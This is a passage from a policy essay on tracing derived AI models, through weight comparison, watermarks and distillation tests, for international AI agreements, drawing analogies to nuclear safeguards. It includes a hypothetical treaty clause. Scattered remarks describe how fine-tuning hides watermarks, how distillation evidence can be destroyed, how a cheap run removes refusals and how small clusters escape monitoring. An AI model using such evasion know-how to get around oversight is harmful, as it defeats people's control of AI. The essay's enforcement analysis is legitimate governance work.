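| 1% false positives, catches all | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.1% false positives, catches 45% | 23 | 10 | 69% |
| 0.1% false positives, catches 79% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Weights, with a p-value limit of 10⁻⁸, catches all | 50 | 0.0001 | Nearly 100% |

The two rows at 0.1 per cent use Chang and colleagues' detection rates. They overstate how well the watermark test works because they assume that all 50 models are students of a watermarked teacher and that inspectors ask about the right subject.

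The high accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues report would also fall in this setting, because only 1 in 200 models here is derived from another, compared with 383 of 531 in their larger collection. Even if nine in ten of a test's positive results are correct when most models are derived, most of its positive results can be wrong when very few are.

The problem gets worse with several declared models. With 20, inspectors would make 200,000 comparisons, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce nearly 2,000 false matches. To expect no more than one false match, they would need a rate of 1 in 200,000. The watermark test can reach that rate only with about 200,000 decoy keys, and the teacher would have to generate a new set of answers for each key.

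Inspectors could use a quick query test to decide which models to examine, then ask for the weights of those it flags. Where the suspicion is fine-tuning, comparing weights would clear almost all of the 100 innocent models. It would not clear a developer accused of distillation, because a distilled model's weights look as unrelated to its teacher's as an independently trained model's do. Running a second query test on the flagged models would help only if the two tests made different errors. If both produced false positives for models with similar training, they would tend to flag the same innocent developers' models.

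### Isotopes, swipes and accounts

Nuclear inspectors also have to draw conclusions from imperfect measurements. Plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when someone last separated the plutonium. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. The IAEA's samples pointed to several separations over about three years, which showed the declaration was incomplete.

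Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can measure the enrichment of single microscopic particles that the cloths pick up. In 2003 these samples revealed highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had not declared any. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts, and comparison with samples from Pakistan later supported this for most of the particles. The particles proved contact with enriched uranium but not who had enriched it. Similarly, a match between two models' weights proves that the models are related but not which came first.

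Accounts give a third kind of evidence. For each period, inspectors calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The material balance is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. For plutonium in a reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. At Japan's Rokkasho plant, which is designed to separate 8 tonnes a year, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore draw up balances more than once a year and rely on cameras and seals as well.

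Comparing weights can be more conclusive than any of these methods. Weights can link a fine-tuned model to a particular family with almost no chance of error, whereas nobody can tell from plutonium atoms which country sold the uranium. Evidence of distillation is much easier to destroy than plutonium's isotopic evidence. A state cannot change plutonium's isotopes without putting it back in a reactor or enriching it, but ordinary fine-tuning improved the student model and hid the watermark from people querying it.

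Nuclear inspectors also seldom have to prove descent from a sample alone, because they trace material through records and check those records with measurements. AI developers could keep similar records by saving copies of a model at each stage of training and logging the sources of its data. The saved copies would also make later tests more reliable, since Rawat and colleagues' method depends on having an earlier version of the suspect model.

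### Declared and undeclared models

All these tests need some access to the suspect, and the amount of access determines what inspectors can find out:

| Access to the suspect | Fine-tuned from a declared model | Distilled from a declared model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Strong evidence | Some evidence, if the teacher had a watermark |
| Questions and answers | Good evidence, unless someone has disguised the model | Some evidence, easily weakened |
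| Only text that the model has written | Weak evidence | No established test |
| None | No test | No test |

Checking a declared model is the easier task. If a state says that its engineers trained the model from scratch, inspectors could compare its weights with those of every other declared model, perhaps on a computer inside the developer's building so that no file leaves the building. They would also have to confirm that the file they inspect is the model in use, for instance by giving both the same questions. If they suspected distillation, they would need the training data, which would contain the teacher model's answers unless the developer had removed them from the record.

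Finding an undeclared model is a different task from proving descent. If an armed force fine-tunes a declared model on its own computers and never connects the result to a public network, inspectors cannot compare its weights or query it. Swipe sampling likewise requires someone to enter the building, but undeclared nuclear work is more likely to be detectable from outside. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect at a distance, and enrichment plants need special materials that suppliers may report. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example takes about an hour on 64 chips and leaves no comparable evidence.

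With a leaked copy of the weights, inspectors could make the same comparison that exposed Miqu's ancestry. If only text leaked, they could try another of Kuditipudi and colleagues' methods, which repeats the last part of the parent's training several times with the data in a different order. If the text fits the original parent better than it fits the retrained versions, it probably came from the parent or a model derived from it. On very small models, 320 tokens were enough, but the test lost its power once someone had fine-tuned the model on an amount of text equal to 1 per cent of its original training. The test is also expensive for large models. For a parent that took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, repeating the last 2 per cent once would cost about $360,000 at the price used earlier.

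## A clause for derived models, and the argument for and against it

Proof that one model came from another is useful only if a rule attaches consequences to it. Published proposals for AI agreements contain few such rules. Most proposals regulate training runs and the chips used for them, and classify each new run by its own size.

### What the proposals say about fine-tuning and distillation

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any post-training run above 10²³. Post-training here means any training that follows a model's pre-training, or any training of a model that existed before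 the agreement, so a developer could not continue pre-training a large older model under the higher limit. The weights of many older models are already public, and the drafters think governments cannot stop people from using those models but can stop them from making large modifications.

For runs above 10²² operations, a developer would have to report its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no report. The limits apply to each run, and the draft does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could therefore argue that ten runs of 9 × 10²² operations are legal, although together they come to nine times the limit of 10²³.

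Ancestry matters in this scheme only because the limit that inspectors apply to a training run depends on whether it started from existing weights. No duties pass from the older model to the newer one. The draft does not ban military use of an existing model or give the original developer's government a special say over who modifies it.

The draft has no specific rule on distillation. A student model that starts from random weights is in pre-training, so the higher limit of 10²⁴ applies, and producing the teacher's answers counts as running a model rather than training one. The agreement's technical body could still leave distillation off the approved list, which covers methods of generating data, but the list applies only to runs above 10²². The draft also restricts research into methods that would dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop superintelligent systems. That might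 cover research into better distillation, but not the use of existing methods.

*Article IV*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, has the same limits but a different default. The developer may go ahead if the inspecting agency does not respond to a report within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. This default is closer to the advance consent that the United States gave Japan, while the requirement for written approval resembles the older case-by-case system.

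One other proposal among the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares regulates modification. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any change that increases a model's capabilities, however little computation it uses. That would cover fine-tuning that adds a skill, but perhaps not fine-tuning that only adapts an existing skill for military use. The survey sorts the proposals' enforcement measures into 34 kinds, from satellite surveillance to whistleblower protection, and none is a system for tracing one model to another.

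The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay on limiting AI, come closest to a descent rule. Aguirre proposes capping training at 10²⁷ operations and requiring registration above 10²⁵. A model's total includes every computation that could have changed its output. The count goes back through any AI model that supplied input and stops where a human made a significant change. A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes its parent's training, and a student's includes its teacher's. The small student in the earlier example took 6 × 10²¹ operations to train. Under Aguirre's method, its total would be about 3,000 times as much, or 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the registration level.

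Aguirre's count is recursive, like ground (e) of INFCIRC/66, but a derived model inherits only a number. A model whose total is high enough needs registration or becomes illegal. The state that supplied the original model gets no right to refuse a modification or a transfer.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest smaller adjustments to existing laws. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they found that general performance rises by about 2 per cent at roughly that point. For distilled and otherwise reused models, they would allow for the possibility that reuse reduced the training compute needed by up to a factor of ten. The small student would then count as 6 × 10²² operations, enough to require a report under the MIRI draft but far below the European threshold of 10²⁵.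 The military fine-tuning run in the earlier example would not count, because it used less than 0.001 per cent of the original compute.

None of these proposals contains a true descent rule, under which the duties attached to a declared model would pass to any model derived from it.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, not taken from any treaty or published proposal, and its figures are placeholders. The "supplier" is the state where a developer trained the declared model. The "holder" is anyone in another state who has received the model's weights, paid for access to it, or holds a model derived from it. The holder's government is responsible for the holder's actions.

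1. Trigger: a state declares every model under its jurisdiction that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or that shows a listed dangerous ability in an agreed test. The developer keeps a sealed copy of the weights for inspectors to examine.
2. Descent: the agreement also covers any model whose developer copied, compressed, merged or further trained a covered model's weights, or built an adapter for them. It covers a model too if the developer deliberately collected more than 10 million tokens of a covered model's output and trained on them.
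3. Minimum size: there is none. The agency may exempt a derived model if tests show that it lacks the abilities that made the original worth declaring, and may withdraw the exemption if those abilities appear later. An exemption does not extend to models that people make from the exempt one.
4. Alteration: the holder may fine-tune a covered model for purposes on an agreed list after notifying the supplier. Any other training, merging or distillation needs the supplier's consent, which the supplier gives by failing to answer within 30 days.
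5. Retransfer: the holder needs the supplier's written consent to send the weights abroad, publish them or provide outputs in bulk for training.
6. Military use: the holder may not use a covered model for any military purpose unless the supplier agrees in writing.
7. Termination: the duties last as long as anyone in the holder's state has a covered model, even if the agreement expires or the state withdraws. They end for a particular model when the agency finds that lawfully published models match it in every listed ability.
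8. Breach: the holder deletes all its copies and derived models under inspection, and the supplier cuts off access and updates. No party to the agreement may run those models or accept them from anyone else.

The second paragraph refers to *covered* models, so, like ground (e), it applies again to every later generation. It uses a fixed number of tokens rather than a percentage because a developer can lower a percentage by adding ordinary text. Ten million tokens is about a thousand long worked solutions, and that threshold may be too strict for a company that only wants a better customer-service system. The word "deliberately" excludes answers that a developer picked up by accident from the open web.

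The clause sets no minimum amount of training because a run costing about $120 can remove a model's refusals. It bases the exemption on the model's ability instead. Its ban on military use follows item-specific safeguards and American supply agreements rather than the looser comprehensive safeguards.

Termination conditions are harder to write for models than for plutonium. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined treaties on nuclear, biological and environmental risks and found that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly specify how a single state may leave. Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume. The clause instead ends duties model by model, because a model that is exceptional today may be ordinary in three years. Publishing a model counts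 towards ending them only if it is lawful, so a holder cannot escape its duties by leaking the weights.

A notice period gives little protection here. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, while Finke suggests four months, based on the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. A state could copy and fine-tune a model within hours of giving notice, so the duties have to continue after withdrawal.

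Inspectors cannot confirm that a state has deleted every copy, so the last sentence of the clause bars any hidden copy from every party's data centres to make it less useful. The MIRI draft goes further and requires a withdrawing state to give up or destroy its large chip clusters. Its notes also mention off-switches that two rival powers could install in each other's data centres. These measures deprive a state of the means to run the model at scale, which inspectors can check more easily than whether it has kept a file.

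### The clause on a chain of four models

Suppose a company in state A trains a model with 200 billion weights, using 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and A declares it. A lets a government agency in state B have the weights for office work. B's army obtains them and fine-tunes the model on its operational reports to recommend targets. A defence contractor in B averages the weights of the army's version with those of another version that a translation company fine-tuned. A firm in state C then pays the contractor for access to the result, collects 100 billion tokens of answers, and trains a student model with 10 billion weights on them.

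| Model | Operations added | MIRI draft | Aguirre's count | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared model | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Legal if it predates the agreement | Above registration level | Declared by A |
| Military fine-tune | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | No report needed | Above registration level | Covered, and a breach without A's written consent |
| Merged model | 4 × 10¹¹ | Probably not a training run | Above registration level | Covered, with A's consent needed again |
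| Distilled student | 6 × 10²¹ | No report needed | Above registration level | Covered, if C is a party |

The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights by a search or learning method. Averaging two sets of weights does not optimise anything, so it would probably not count as one.

The clause covers the whole merged model without calculating A's share, which would be difficult to define because both parent models came from A's model. If the translation company's version had also included weights from a model supplied by a fourth state, that state would have equal rights over the result, and the contractor would need permission from both A and the fourth state.

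At the last step, the contractor needs A's consent to provide outputs in bulk, even though no weights leave B. The firm in C must treat its student as a covered model, but only if C has joined the agreement. Otherwise, A can complain to B about the sale but has no claim on the student. The agency might exempt the student if it had learned only to summarise reports, but the student would probably fail the test if the firm had collected targeting recommendations.

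All of this assumes that someone detects the derived models. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips from declaration, and calculates that 16 of them would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, the army's fine-tuning would take about two hours if it used an adapter to save memory. Generating the student's training data would take about a month, and training the student would take between four and five days. Every model in the chain after the first could therefore be made on a cluster that nobody has to report.

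### The argument in five premises

The case for such a clause depends on five premises:

1. A derived model inherits what made its source worth controlling.
2. A rule can set workable bounds on descent.
3. Inspectors can prove descent or fairly presume it.
4. Somebody can enforce the conditions after a transfer.
5. Following descent adds something to covering every capable model directly.

The first four concern whether the clause could work, and the last whether anyone needs it.

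### Whether the danger is inherited

The evidence that a derived model inherits the original's capabilities is strong when the two share weights, because fine-tuning starts from everything the original can do and a short run seldom removes much of it. Distillation can also pass on a great deal. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that a student model can gain the teacher's core capabilities without its safety measures. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, explains that a teacher's outputs can help with both main phases of a student's training. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 describe distilling leading models. The researchers most wanted step-by-step reasoning, which is the most expensive ability to build.

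But a student model may acquire only some of its teacher's abilities. Any plutonium that forms in safeguarded fuel is itself a material that safeguards cover, while a student that has learned only school mathematics from its teacher may lack the teacher's other abilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the student's developer can obtain and how much computing power it has. A clause that treated every student as if it were as capable as its teacher would burden many harmless models.

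The exemption for models that lack the listed abilities deals with most of this, but it relies on tests, which can miss an ability that the tester does not know how to bring out. The MIRI draft provides for repeated evaluation because a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. For the same reason, the illustrative clause lets the agency withdraw an exemption. The premise is therefore a sound starting presumption for student models, and for fine-tuned copies it is as close to a general fact as this field offers.

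### Whether descent has a boundary

Aguirre's count includes any computation that might have affected the result, unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. If a declared model wrote part of the training code for a new model, and no human changed that part significantly, the declared model's training would count towards the new one. The same would apply to unedited web pages that the declared model wrote. If descent were defined this way, nearly every new model would descend from a declared one as developers rely more on AI for code and text, and the category would no longer distinguish derived models from others.

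A narrower list of acts avoids this, because a developer knows when it has copied weights or deliberately trained on outputs. The illustrative clause covers those acts and leaves out help with coding, grading and design. It misses a successor that AI agents design without passing on weights or training text. A rule broad enough to cover that successor would also cover almost everything else.

A deeper objection is that no conserved quantity passes from one model to the next. The 0.3 threshold in INFCIRC/66 and the principle of proportionality both rely on dividing a measurable amount of plutonium, and a merged model has no equivalent quantity.

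The basic rule on produced material does not require a quantity, however. It covers any material formed in or by the use of safeguarded material, and the agency needs a quantity only when it divides coverage or decides how often to inspect. An all-or-nothing clause for AI can likewise cover a merged model in full. The drawback is that consent rights accumulate. A model that combines weights from five suppliers needs permission from all of them, and any one can refuse. The American agreement with Japan allows one supplier to act for another with equivalent rights, and AI suppliers could arrange something similar.

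MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft accepts that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and proposes counting chips instead. Chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, so inspectors can keep something like a material balance for them. This works for large training runs but does little about the last three models in the chain, which need too few chips for the count to catch.

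### Whether inspectors can prove it

Comparing weights gives strong evidence of fine-tuning, while the evidence for distillation is much weaker and a developer can easily destroy it. A clause that covers both would therefore be enforceable mainly against developers who start from the original model's weights. It could also encourage developers to distil a model rather than fine-tune it, because distillation is harder to detect.

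Records could reduce the difference. The MIRI draft requires developers to give inspectors supervised access to all training data for runs above 10²² operations. Inspectors could search that data for a declared model's answers, which is easier than looking for traces of them in the finished student. An agreement could then presume descent if the developer refuses access or has no records. But the small student's training is below the reporting level, and lowering that level would require many more university groups and small companies to file reports.

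As with copied plants, a presumption of derivation is fair only to those who accepted it in advance. A developer that held a declared model's weights, or signed a contract for bulk access, could reasonably have to show that its next model is independent, but a developer that never dealt with the supplier should not have to.

The premise holds for a model built from another model's weights if inspectors can examine both. For a distilled model, it holds only if most developers keep honest records, and the developers most worth catching have the least reason to keep them.

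### Whether anyone can enforce conditions after a transfer

The most damaging objection to the clause is that weights are easy to copy. A state that breaches an agreement on weights can send a copy to an ally and show inspectors an empty disk. The declared model in the chain would run on two H100 chips once compressed to 4 bits per weight. Excluding it from monitored data centres would stop a state from serving it to millions of people, but not from using it in a headquarters.

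Small sites are also hard to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably identify a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. A centre with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with no distinctive signs outside. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that large. The survey concludes that as violations require less computation, finding hidden chips will be the first part of any agreement to fail. Producing the fine-tuned and merged models in the chain already takes very little computation.

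Defenders of the clause can reply that nuclear promises also bind states, not the material itself. India kept the plutonium from Canada's reactor, but it lost decades of nuclear trade because it broke what Canada regarded as a promise. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation, which matters more while they still gain from trading with each other. A prohibition can also work even if some copies go undetected. An army that must hide a model from inspectors, contractors and potential whistleblowers cannot easily buy support for it, use it on a large scale or share it with allies.

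The supplier is in a much stronger position if it never hands over the weights, because it can limit access before the recipient acquires the capability rather than demand deletion afterwards. Even so, CNAS considers current defences against distillation insufficient.

Published weights are a separate problem because there is no holder with a contract and no access to withdraw. For weights that are already public, the clause could still bind governments, for example by forbidding their armed forces to use models derived from those weights, but it could not realistically require millions of private users to ask for consent. For new models, the clause treats publication as a transfer to everyone and requires the holder to get permission. A supplier that publishes its own model gives up its consent rights, so an agreement that relied only on suppliers would need a separate rule on publication.

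Publication elsewhere would also limit how long the conditions mattered. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers lawfully published equally capable models seven months after an American model was declared, the illustrative clause would then release the American model from the conditions. Seven months of control may still be worth having if defenders use the time to fix software flaws, but it is much shorter than control under conditions that last as long as plutonium does.

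This premise is the weakest of the five because nobody has a convincing way to enforce conditions on a copy that a determined government hides. Conditions on access are enforceable, and conditions on a state's open and official conduct are partly enforceable.

### Whether descent adds anything to direct coverage

The best argument against tracking a model's descent at all comes from nuclear history. Most countries moved to comprehensive safeguards, which made rules about origin largely unnecessary for inspectors. If an AI agreement can cover every model with a dangerous ability, its inspectors can ignore ancestry too. Such an agreement would also cover a successor designed by AI agents, which a descent rule misses.

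Direct coverage is harder for AI than for nuclear material. An inspector can identify plutonium with an instrument, and the agency treats nearly all of it as usable in a weapon. But establishing whether a model has a dangerous ability takes careful testing, and there are too many models to test them all. Descent can help to decide which ones to test first. A small model with a declared ancestor deserves more attention than one of the same size trained from scratch on children's stories.

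Training compute, the usual substitute for testing, becomes less reliable with time. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, less than the small student's training run. The drafters want to restrict research partly to stop this decline. If the trend continues, regulators must either lower the threshold until it covers hobbyists or find another way to choose which models to regulate. Using descent as a criterion would help with models that get their ability from another model, but not with those that reach it independently.

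The MIRI draft also explains why its approach might come too late. Its restrictions focus on training because the drafters want to halt development before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Once such a model exists, they write, governance must control both training and use. An agreement signed at that point would have to cover who holds the weights and what the holders make from them, which a limit on new training runs would not do.

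Comprehensive nuclear safeguards also did not make supplier conditions redundant. Japan and Saudi Arabia both have comprehensive safeguards agreements, yet the United States kept consent rights in its own agreements with them. Suppliers keep these conditions because they want to decide on uses that the general rules permit. Australia, for example, forbids the use of its uranium for naval propulsion, which the general rules allow.

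The survival of supplier consent conditions does not prove that they work, or that an AI agreement should contain them. They have had the most effect when the buyer needed more supplies or protection, and a state with a copy of the weights may need neither. Governments could instead agree to cover dangerous models directly and leave consent to separate supply contracts, as nuclear states do. Those contracts would still have to define a derived model, so drafting a definition would be useful either way.

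A clause that covers models because they derive from declared ones is therefore least useful where inspectors can test any model they choose, and most useful where they must decide which models to look for. It also gives suppliers a say over military use and onward transfer, which direct coverage cannot do. Both uses require someone to be able to find out that the derived model exists.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

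The people who draft AI agreements mostly use nuclear law to show that governments have accepted similar intrusions before. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement, also cites the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases in a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Scher asks listeners to conclude only that similar things exist, not that the proposed treaty would be normal or certain to succeed. The draft's notes likewise treat precedent as evidence that a mechanism is politically and practically possible, and argue separately that it would be effective.

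The draft borrows from nuclear practice mainly for hardware, citing the IAEA's cameras, seals and facility inspections as precedents for monitoring data centres and chip factories. Its notes do not cover the rule on produced material, although that is the part of safeguards closest to the problem of derived models. The focus on hardware is understandable, because chips resemble nuclear material much more than models do in being scarce, countable and hard to make.

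A critic can also argue that the nuclear system's record would be a failure by the drafters' own standard. The NPT probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it would otherwise have been, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons anyway. The drafters think a single superintelligence anywhere could end human life, so a system with four exceptions would not be good enough. They therefore propose stricter terms than any nuclear treaty has, including a right to attack facilities as a last resort. Derived models mostly present a smaller danger, such as help with a cyberattack or a better targeting system. A rule that prevented most violations but missed some could still be worthwhile for those models, so the nuclear record is a weaker objection to it.

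The analogy, like Finke's recommendations, also assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would regard AI as a risk comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, despite the expense and the unprecedented intrusion on their sovereignty, because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. If governments do not see AI that way, they are unlikely to admit inspectors to military data centres to look for a fine-tuned model, and suppliers will have only the terms they can negotiate.

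Nuclear suppliers had bargaining power because they could offer reactors and fuel. The MIRI draft offers its members AI chips under supervision and denies them to outsiders. A clause on derived models would need its own offer, most obviously access to the best models. But companies that keep their weights secret already sell that access without giving up control of the weights. Consent rights over weights would therefore matter mainly to governments that insist on holding a copy themselves, perhaps because they fear that a foreign company could switch off a model their ministries depend on. Those governments would also be the least willing to let a supplier decide what they may do with their copy.
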